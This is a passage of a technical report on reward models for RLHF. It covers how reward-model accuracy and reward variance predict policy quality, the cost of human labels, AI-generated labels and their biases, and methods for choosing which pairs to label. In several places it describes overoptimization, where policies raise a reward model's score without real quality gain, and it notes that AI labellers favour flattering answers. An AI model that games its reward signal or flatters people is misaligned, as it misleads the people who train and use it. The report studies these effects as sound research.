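| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Before PPO, the policy scored 46.0 in mathematics and 56.8 on average. All four reward models improved it by similar amounts. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average, although the averages differ by only 1.2 points.

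The larger reward model raised the policy's mathematics score by five points when trained on UltraFeedback alone, but the larger data mixture lowered the score at both reward-model sizes. The mathematics scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. On a test of that size, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the five-point gain could be partly due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the mixture raised the score of the policy trained with the larger reward model from 26.7% to 31.6%.

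The prompts used in PPO explain some of this, because the policy can learn from the reward model only about answers to those prompts. The policies in the table trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so they had little chance to benefit from what the reward model learned from the mixture about other material. When Ivison and colleagues switched to prompts from the training set of the mathematics benchmark, both 70-billion-parameter reward models produced large gains, and the best policy reached 62%. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's.

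The choice of preference data had a far larger effect than the choice of reward model. The researchers also trained the same starting policy with DPO on 14 datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Training on half a million comparisons from Reddit votes left the average almost unchanged at 56.9. HelpSteer's 9,270 comparisons raised it to 58.0, and HH-RLHF's 158,530 raised it to 58.1. Training on 34,269 Chatbot Arena votes produced the lowest average, 51.5, because the safety score dropped from 91.8 to 58.1. Arena voters apparently prefer answers that comply with requests, even unsafe ones, so removing careless votes would not have solved this problem.

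One comparison in the DPO experiment changed only the labels. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Choosing the preferred answer by the average of the separate scores produced a policy with an average score of 61.0, and choosing it by the overall score produced one with 60.3. This difference is consistent with the evidence that better labels improve the policy, but it is small.

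### A case for moderate accuracy

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that a reward model can be too accurate. They trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. They took reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness from different points in training, with accuracies between 44% and 77%, and ran PPO against each. The best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

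The evidence for a real optimum at moderate accuracy is weak. The policies were scored by other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best ones being tested. These scoring models could easily miss a small improvement or reward a mistake they share with the model being tested. The researchers also looked for the best result among many runs. If most of the reward models are moderately accurate, the run that scores highest by chance will probably use one of them, even if accuracy makes no difference.

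Chen and colleagues suggest that the successful reward models gave more varied scores, which let the policy explore. Their scores varied more than those of the most accurate reward model on relevance and completeness, but less on factuality. Still, the size of the differences between scores matters.

### What a point of accuracy should be worth

A simple calculation shows what to expect if accuracy were all that mattered. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and that both are Gaussian. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, the reward model ranks a random pair correctly with probability

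accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

In best-of-n sampling, the answer with the highest score then has ρ times the quality gain that a perfect judge would achieve with the same n. Solving for ρ gives

share of the achievable gain = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

| Accuracy | Share of the achievable gain | Added by one more point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3.1 points |
| 60% | 31% | 3.0 points |
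| 70% | 59% | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 81% | 1.8 points |
| 90% | 95% | 0.9 points |

If each doubling of the number of comparisons adds one to two points of accuracy, a reward model at 70% accuracy gains 2.5 to 5 percentage points of the achievable improvement per doubling. Accuracy here is measured against true quality, not against the labels. If 16% of the labels are careless mistakes, a reward model that matches 70% of all labels picks the better answer 79% of the time and would already capture about 80% of the achievable gain.

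In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) started from the same Gaussian assumptions and tested how well real reward models follow them. They trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each with a different share of its labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the copy's accuracy with the gain from optimising a policy against the copy, as a share of the gain from optimising against the gold model itself.

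The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality, which is 1 if both put the reward models in the same order, was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. A correlation of 0.75 is good enough to rule out the worse candidates, though Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. It helps less in choosing between close candidates, because reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. There was almost no overoptimization when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but when 15% of its labels were flipped, true quality declined for nearly every copy. True quality never declines in the Gaussian calculation, so these copies must have made systematic errors that their accuracy did not reflect.

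Expected calibration error correlated only weakly with the results of best-of-n sampling (0.17) and PPO (0.06). This fits the earlier finding that flipping labels can improve a reward model's calibration on a benchmark while making the model worse.

### Scores that are too close together

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score gaps, so an accurate reward model can still improve the policy very slowly if its scores are close together.

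Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a general result. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores across the answers that the current policy is likely to give to a prompt. If it is low, both the score and true quality improve slowly, however accurate the reward model is. More precisely, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

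1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. An extreme case illustrates the problem. A reward model could rank every answer correctly and still give nearly identical scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to write, with large gaps only between answers it never writes.

To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model as the gold standard and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models from UltraFeedback. A sixth was the gold model with its scores squeezed together in a way that kept their order. All scores were on the same scale, so that a reward model could not gain variance just by using larger numbers:

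| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
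| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even the unaltered gold model improved the policy less than one of the trained reward models did during the first couple of passes through the prompts. With longer training, the imperfect reward models lost their advantage, because the true quality of the policies trained on them levelled off sooner and could decline.

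After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because the calculation included only six models and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

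Label noise also affects the variance, because random flips shrink the gaps between scores. Large gaps shrink more than small ones. With 30% of labels flipped, a gap of 1 shrinks to 37% of its size and a gap of 3 to 25%. A developer could partly compensate by lowering β, because the best policy under a KL penalty depends only on the score divided by β. But lowering β scales every gap by the same factor, so the policy would still learn too little from clear differences relative to slight ones.

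However, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on flipped labels moved further from its starting point than the one trained on clean labels, and in a worse direction, so slow learning is probably not the main way noise does damage.

### Answers the test set doesn't cover

Accuracy on UltraFeedback would have been a poor basis for choosing among the five trained reward models in Razin's table. The model trained only on other models' answers had the highest UltraFeedback accuracy, at 76.2%, but agreed with the gold model on only 58.7% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The model trained entirely on the policy's answers had the lowest UltraFeedback accuracy but the highest accuracy on the policy's own answers, at 66.0%. By the Gaussian formula, best-of-n sampling would achieve 48% of the possible gain with the model trained on the policy's answers and 27% with the one trained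 on other models' answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate only on other models' answers were ineffective for training policies and tended to cause overoptimization.

Wen and colleagues got a different result when they replaced RewardBench's answers with answers from the policy's own starting model. The correlation with the outcome of PPO rose from 0.61 to 0.65, but for best-of-n sampling it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The two studies can be reconciled because their reward models were trained differently. Wen's were trained on the same pairs and differed only in how many labels were wrong, so a model that was worse on one kind of answer was generally worse on all of them. Razin's were trained on different answers, and each was best on the kind it was trained on.

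In Wen's experiment, the quality of the test answers mattered more than which model had written them. Pairs of a middling answer and a poor one best predicted the results of best-of-n sampling, while pairs of a very good answer and a middling one best predicted the results of PPO. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy further, towards answers that best-of-n sampling would rarely find. A test set full of obvious mistakes measures whether the reward model can detect them, which matters only at the start of PPO.

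How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's results also depends on the prompts used to measure it. In best-of-n sampling, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the policy's mathematics results, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. With PPO, accuracy in no category predicted the mathematics results well, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

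### When accuracy is a fair guide

Accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness most reliably in best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method, whatever its reward variance. The same should hold approximately for imperfect models, as long as the test pairs resemble the policy's answers.

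Accuracy on fresh comparisons is also a reasonable guide for comparing reward models that differ only in the number or quality of their labels, as in Wen's experiment and the comparison of five training methods. Most of this report's results on data size and flipped labels come from such comparisons. A developer who doubles a dataset, or corrects a tenth of its labels, and sees this accuracy rise can expect a better policy. The size of the improvement depends on how long the policy trains and on the mistakes that remain.

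Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between reward models with different base models or training data, especially for PPO. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, the best reward model varied from policy to policy and was not always the most accurate. The least accurate one had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it produced the largest increase in its own score, without a matching gain in true quality. A reward model needs both reasonable accuracy and enough variance.

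Switching to another accuracy benchmark is unlikely to help. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared five sets of benchmark scores for 17 reward models and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. If one of these benchmarks ranks reward models in the wrong order for a particular policy, the others will probably rank them in much the same order.

The alternative is to measure the policy itself, but a full training run for every candidate is expensive. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore trained policies with different reward models, had the public vote on the policies' answers, and looked for cheaper measurements that predict the votes. They considered 12 metrics in 12 domains, covering both human preferences and answers that a program can check. For a single project, a developer can do something similar on a small scale by having each reward model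 choose among 16 answers from the current policy and asking people which choices they prefer. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, the reward model that did best in best-of-16 sampling went on to produce the best policy, while the one that did best on RewardBench produced the worst.

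## What one more label is worth beside larger models, AI feedback and better selection

A developer who wants a better reward model can buy more human labels, train a larger reward model, have a language model do the labelling, or choose more carefully which pairs people judge. Each additional label adds less than the one before, so buying more looks expensive beside the other options. However, most of the evidence for the largest savings comes from experiments that used a model or an existing dataset in place of annotators.

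### The price of another point

If accuracy rises by s points with each doubling of the number of comparisons D, one more label adds about

s / (D × ln 2)

points, where ln 2 is 0.693. For large batches the formula is too optimistic, because the return falls along the way. At the summarisation study's 1.1 points per doubling, a full extra point takes 88% more comparisons than the developer already has.

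*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated the price of a human preference label from the list prices of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. A Reddit post with two summaries averages 304 words, so one comparison costs about $0.67, excluding the expense of training annotators.

Longer conversations cost more to label. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post written when the model came out, estimates that Meta spent $8 million to $25 million on preference data. The range is wide partly because the post's author revised the figures after publication. They are based on vendors' usual rates, not Meta's accounts. For 1.4 million comparisons, they work out to about $6 to $18 per label.

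| Comparisons so far | Gain from 1,000 more | Labels for one more point | Cost at $0.67 each | Cost at $6 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.20 points | 7,000 | $4,700 | $42,000 |
| 64,000 | 0.025 points | 56,000 | $38,000 | $340,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0016 points | 880,000 | $590,000 | $5.3 million |

The last row assumes that the gain per doubling stays the same far beyond the range of the summarisation study.

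The same curve can be used to express any other improvement in terms of labels. A method that adds g points of accuracy is worth as much as multiplying the number of comparisons by 2^(g/s). At s = 1.1 points per doubling, one point is worth a factor of 1.9, 3.7 points a factor of ten, and 11 points a factor of a thousand. Claims of enormous savings in labels are therefore less surprising than they sound, because when each doubling adds so little accuracy, it takes a huge number of labels to match a moderate improvement.

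### A larger reward model

Doubling the reward model's parameters raised accuracy by 1.8 points in the summarisation study, but by only 0.4 to 0.5 points in the WebGPT and Anthropic studies. Whether that is a better use of money than doubling the labels depends on what each doubling costs. Developers pay for a label once and can reuse it in every later model, whereas extra parameters add to the bill whenever the model trains or scores an answer.

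A developer with 64,000 comparisons and a reward model of 6.5 billion parameters could buy another 64,000 labels at $0.67 each, for $43,000, or move to a model of 13 billion parameters. The larger model needs roughly six more operations per added parameter for each token in training, and two for each token in scoring. If a prompt and answer together have 500 tokens, training on the original comparisons and scoring a million answers for PPO takes about 9 × 10^18 more operations. On a processor that performs 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that takes 25 hours and costs $50, which would be a low price even for a gain of 0.4 points.

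This calculation assumes that a suitable language model of the larger size already exists, and it covers only one training run. If the developer uses the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers for a billion user requests, the extra parameters cost about $580,000, and more labels become the cheaper option.

If the gains from more labels and from a larger reward model are both logarithmic, and both costs grow in proportion to quantity, a budget is best divided in proportion to the gain each gives per doubling. Labels would then get 38% of the money using the summarisation study's figures, 67% using Anthropic's and 82% using WebGPT's. A developer who spends $43,000 on labels and $50 on computation is far from all of these splits and should try the largest reward model available, although a larger model cannot learn a preference that none of the labels express.

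### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues tested AI feedback on OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 relabel the existing pairs, then trained one reward model on its labels and another on the original human labels. They trained a policy against each reward model and had people judge the policies' answers. Both setups used the same pairs, model size and training algorithm.

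| Task | Labels | Reward-model accuracy on human choices | Policy's result with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Human | 79.3% | Beat the starting policy 73% of the time |
| Summaries | AI | 74.2% | Beat the starting policy 71% of the time |
| Helpfulness | Human | 76.0% | Beat the starting policy 64% of the time |
| Helpfulness | AI | 67.8% | Beat the starting policy 63% of the time |
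| Harmlessness | Human | 72.1% | 76% of answers harmless |
| Harmlessness | AI | 69.7% | 88% of answers harmless |

When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained with AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. Human labels had a clear advantage in reward model accuracy, but that accuracy was measured on held-out choices from the same human datasets, which favours a reward model that has learned those annotators' habits.

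The experiment did not keep spending equal. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 for an AI label, based on two GPT-4 queries at 2023 prices, so the same money would have bought eleven times as many AI labels as human ones. The AI labels were also probabilities, such as 60 to 40, while each human label only named a winner. This may have helped the AI labels, since soft labels keep a reward model from becoming overconfident.

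A weaker labeller did surprisingly little damage to the trained policy. On summaries, the large PaLM 2 matched 78.0% of human choices and the smallest version matched 62.7%. If the errors were random, each of the smaller model's labels would carry a fifth as much information as one of the larger model's. But the policy trained on the smaller model's labels beat the starting policy 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the larger model's. The lost information would be equivalent to halving the number of labels 2.3 times, and each halving has little effect.

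More recently, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o with the original human labels, using DPO for training. On summaries, the policy trained on AI labels beat its starting point 59.2% of the time, and the one trained on human labels did so 59.4% of the time. On Anthropic's data, the figures were 49.2% and 51.0%, so neither set of labels improved the policy much. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the answers, so the result is weaker evidence about human preferences than Lee's.

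### Biases in AI labels

Language models have systematic biases that more labels from the same model cannot remove, such as favouring an answer because of its position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the large PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging the judgements from both orders cancels much of this bias but doubles the cost of labelling.

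Other biases remain when AI labels replace human ones. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers and answers that flatter the user. The biases of different human labellers partly cancel, but a single AI labeller brings the same biases to the whole dataset, so further labels should stop helping sooner.

Small changes to the labelling prompt can also affect the policy more than the change in agreement would suggest. A detailed prompt that asked for reasoning raised PaLM 2's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%. That makes each label worth 15% more by the rule for random errors, which should hardly be noticeable. Yet human judges preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. The prompt may have removed a systematic error, though with only two policies the result could also be luck.

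Training on human and AI labels together did not improve on training on human labels alone. The policy trained on both beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained only on human labels, a difference within the margin of error. The AI labelled a dataset that people had already labelled, so it gave existing pairs a second label and added no new pairs.

Lee and colleagues also tested a direct method that needs no comparisons. The language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during the policy's training, and the rating serves as the reward. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, people preferred the direct method's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's comparisons. The direct method avoids the errors of an intermediate reward model, and its scores do not become outdated as the policy changes.

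### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

Instead of choosing between people and models, developers can let a model label everything and ask people about the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues' method finds them as follows:

1. A language model labels all the pairs, using a written description of the task.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and scores every pair, and the pairs are ranked by how far the chosen answer scores above the rejected one.
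3. Where the chosen answer scores far below the rejected one, the method reverses the label without asking anybody.
4. People label a batch of the next most doubtful pairs.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that the last reward model supported most strongly. The process then starts again from the ranking.

After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the full dataset. On Anthropic's data, with human labels for 6% of the pairs, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, with human labels for 7%, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy much less.

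Both the human labels and the extra weight on them were necessary. In a test with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy on Anthropic's data. Accuracy was still about 75% after five rounds without human labels, and also after five rounds with human labels but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful AI labels.

These savings depend on unusually clean labels. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in the summaries. They then used the corrected labels both as the human answers and as the test. The method used few of these "human" answers, but producing them took every human label in the dataset. It was also already known that a reward model could learn them.

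If real annotators contradicted the reference on 25% of the pairs sent to them, the method would need roughly four times as many human labels by the rule for random errors, or 24% of the dataset instead of 6%. For the summaries, 7% would become 19%. The true figures could be higher, because the method selects pairs that are hard to judge. The saving would still be large. At Lee's prices, human labels for all 161,000 of Anthropic's pairs cost $108,000, while AI labels for all of them and human labels for 24% cost about $36,000.

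### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered methods use human labels to measure the AI's bias and subtract it. Suppose a language model favours long answers. On pairs that both people and the model have labelled, the two sets of labels push the reward model in different directions, and the difference is an estimate of the bias. If g stands for the update that a set of labels would cause, the corrected update is

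g(human labels) + λ × [g(AI labels on other pairs) − g(AI labels on the same pairs)]

The bracketed term averages zero if both sets of pairs are random samples from the same pool, so the AI's bias cancels on average for any value of λ. The extra AI-labelled pairs also reduce the scatter, but no number of them can bring it below S/n, where n is the number of human-labelled pairs in a training step and S is the part of the variation that AI labels do not predict.

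Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, get below it by accepting some bias. If B is the size of the AI's bias in the update, and AI labels are plentiful, the best weight for the human correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

With B² = 0.01 and S = 1, the weight is 0.09 for 10 human-labelled pairs, 0.5 for 100 and 0.91 for 1,000. When human labels are scarce, a noisy estimate of the bias can do more harm than the bias itself. The method adjusts the weights during training because nobody knows B and S in advance.

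In one test, 1% of the labels were trusted and the rest had 20% random errors. A reward model trained with this method reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for a method that removes all the bias and 64% for the trusted labels alone. In a test with DPO, where the other labels had 10% errors, the method reached 72% with 5% trusted labels, while training on trusted labels alone reached 68% even with 30% trusted labels.

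The DPO result is weak evidence about human labels, because the data was UltraFeedback, whose supposedly human labels came from a language model. Random errors are also a poor imitation of AI bias. By the rule for random errors, plainly mixing the two kinds of label, with 5% trusted, should have been equivalent to using about 38,000 clean labels, but it gave 67% accuracy, slightly below the accuracy from 17,400 clean labels alone. This mixed-label baseline may have been badly trained.

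Frankel and colleagues also used real reward models as labellers. With one that matched the reference labels 82% of the time, their method reached 76%, compared with 66% for trusted labels alone. With an untrained model that matched them 50% of the time, the method still reached 71%. Labels at chance level contain no information about preferences, so part of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps from the method damping noisy updates.

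### Comparisons from web text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on comparisons that cost almost nothing to make and required no human or AI judgment. They split web documents in two and, for each first half, treated the real continuation as the preferred answer and continuations from other documents as the rejected ones.

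*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* reports that training reward models on 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical text raised their accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points on average, and by up to 16.1 points on mathematics. When used to select answers or train a policy, these models improved mathematical results at least as much as conventional reward models of similar size.

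Training a model to tell a text's real continuation from an unrelated one teaches it which statements follow from others, and that is most of what matters in a mathematical argument. It should help less with choosing between two coherent answers that differ in tone or tact. It is probably most useful as preparation for training on human comparisons, like the forum votes that helped most when those comparisons were scarce.

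### Choosing which pairs to label

The largest claimed saving in labels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on fewer than 20,000 choices and matched the performance of one trained on 200,000. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the annotators, drawing each choice at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

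The baseline first collected all its choices between answers from the starting policy, then trained a reward model and a new policy. The efficient version updated both models after every 64 choices, so the choices were always between answers from the current policy. Earlier attempts at this kind of online training collapsed after a while, but adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal prevented this.

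The efficient version also chose which pairs of answers to have labeled. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicted how likely each answer was to win against each of the others. The simulated annotator then judged the pair on which the predictions varied most. If all the networks predict a 50% chance, the pair is probably a near-tie, and the method skips it. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, one label can show which half is right. For example, one prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, and the policy's answers included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Labeling that pair would teach the reward model nothing. The method instead chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

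The tenfold saving is relative to a weak baseline, which collects its data once from a fixed policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration*, a theoretical paper on the same problem, notes that most implementations work this way. But Anthropic and Meta were already collecting fresh comparisons about every week in 2022 and 2023. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that updated every 25,600 choices, and it also did better than the baseline, so a developer who already works in rounds would save less. According to them, earlier work on active selection reported twofold to fivefold savings.

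They also project a 1,000-fold reduction in labels, with a million choices working as well as a billion would for the baseline. This projection relies on curves fitted to at most 200,000 choices, and the baseline's curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many. Because the curves are so flat, a small error in slope leads to a very large error in the estimated number of labels.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses a related method that rewards the policy for exploring answers about which past comparisons provide little information. The method did better than strong baselines on several benchmarks.

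### Filtering by score difference

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, appear to recommend the opposite, keeping the pairs that a reward model finds clear. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, ranked the pairs by the difference between the two scores, and trained a new reward model on those with the largest differences. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies' answers with the preferred answers in the test data:

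| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset by score difference | Share of pairs kept by score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Lin and colleagues tested the filter fairly by trying several sizes of both filtered and random subsets. However, the filter saves no annotation because it needs a reward model already trained on all the labels. The new reward models were about as accurate on held-out choices as the old ones. They differed mainly in how confidently they separated the answers, which matters for PPO.

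The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because one selects pairs before labelling and the other filters them afterwards. Paying to label a clear pair wastes money, since the reward model can already predict the answer. Once pairs are labelled, the close ones are the most likely to have labels that are due to chance. A developer could use uncertainty to choose which pairs to label, then use score differences to choose which to keep, although filtering too strictly leaves only easy examples. In Lin's tests, performance generally fell when the filter kept less than half of the data.

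### From simulated annotators to people

Lee's comparison of human and AI labels used real annotators and real judges. The larger savings, from routing, correction and exploration, come from experiments with simulated or existing labels. These methods select difficult pairs, on which real annotators may make more mistakes. If annotators are wrong on 20% of random pairs but 30% of selected ones, each selected label carries 44% as much information as a random one, and a tenfold saving shrinks to about 4.4-fold.

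Asghari's simulated annotator made more random errors on close pairs, so the tenfold figure already includes some of this loss. But the simulator had a single set of preferences, whereas real annotators differ in taste and sometimes make the same mistakes. It also scored the final policies. If it scored some kind of answer too highly, the policy could learn to produce such answers, and the test would count this as an improvement.

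Human judgement is still part of training even when people don't look at most of the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces it to the reference solutions, rules and environments that people create. In preference data, a few human labels can guide a much larger number of machine labels, as in Skywork's curation of 26 million pairs. The human labels are also the only direct evidence of whether the machine's judgements match what people want.

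A human label used for testing keeps its value however large the training set becomes. A thousand human labels on fresh pairs cost about $670 at Lee's price. Adding them to 64,000 training comparisons would raise accuracy by 0.025 points. As a test set, they measure how often an AI labeller agrees with people to within about three percentage points, and can reveal a bias towards long or flattering answers before the labeller repeats it across millions of labels.
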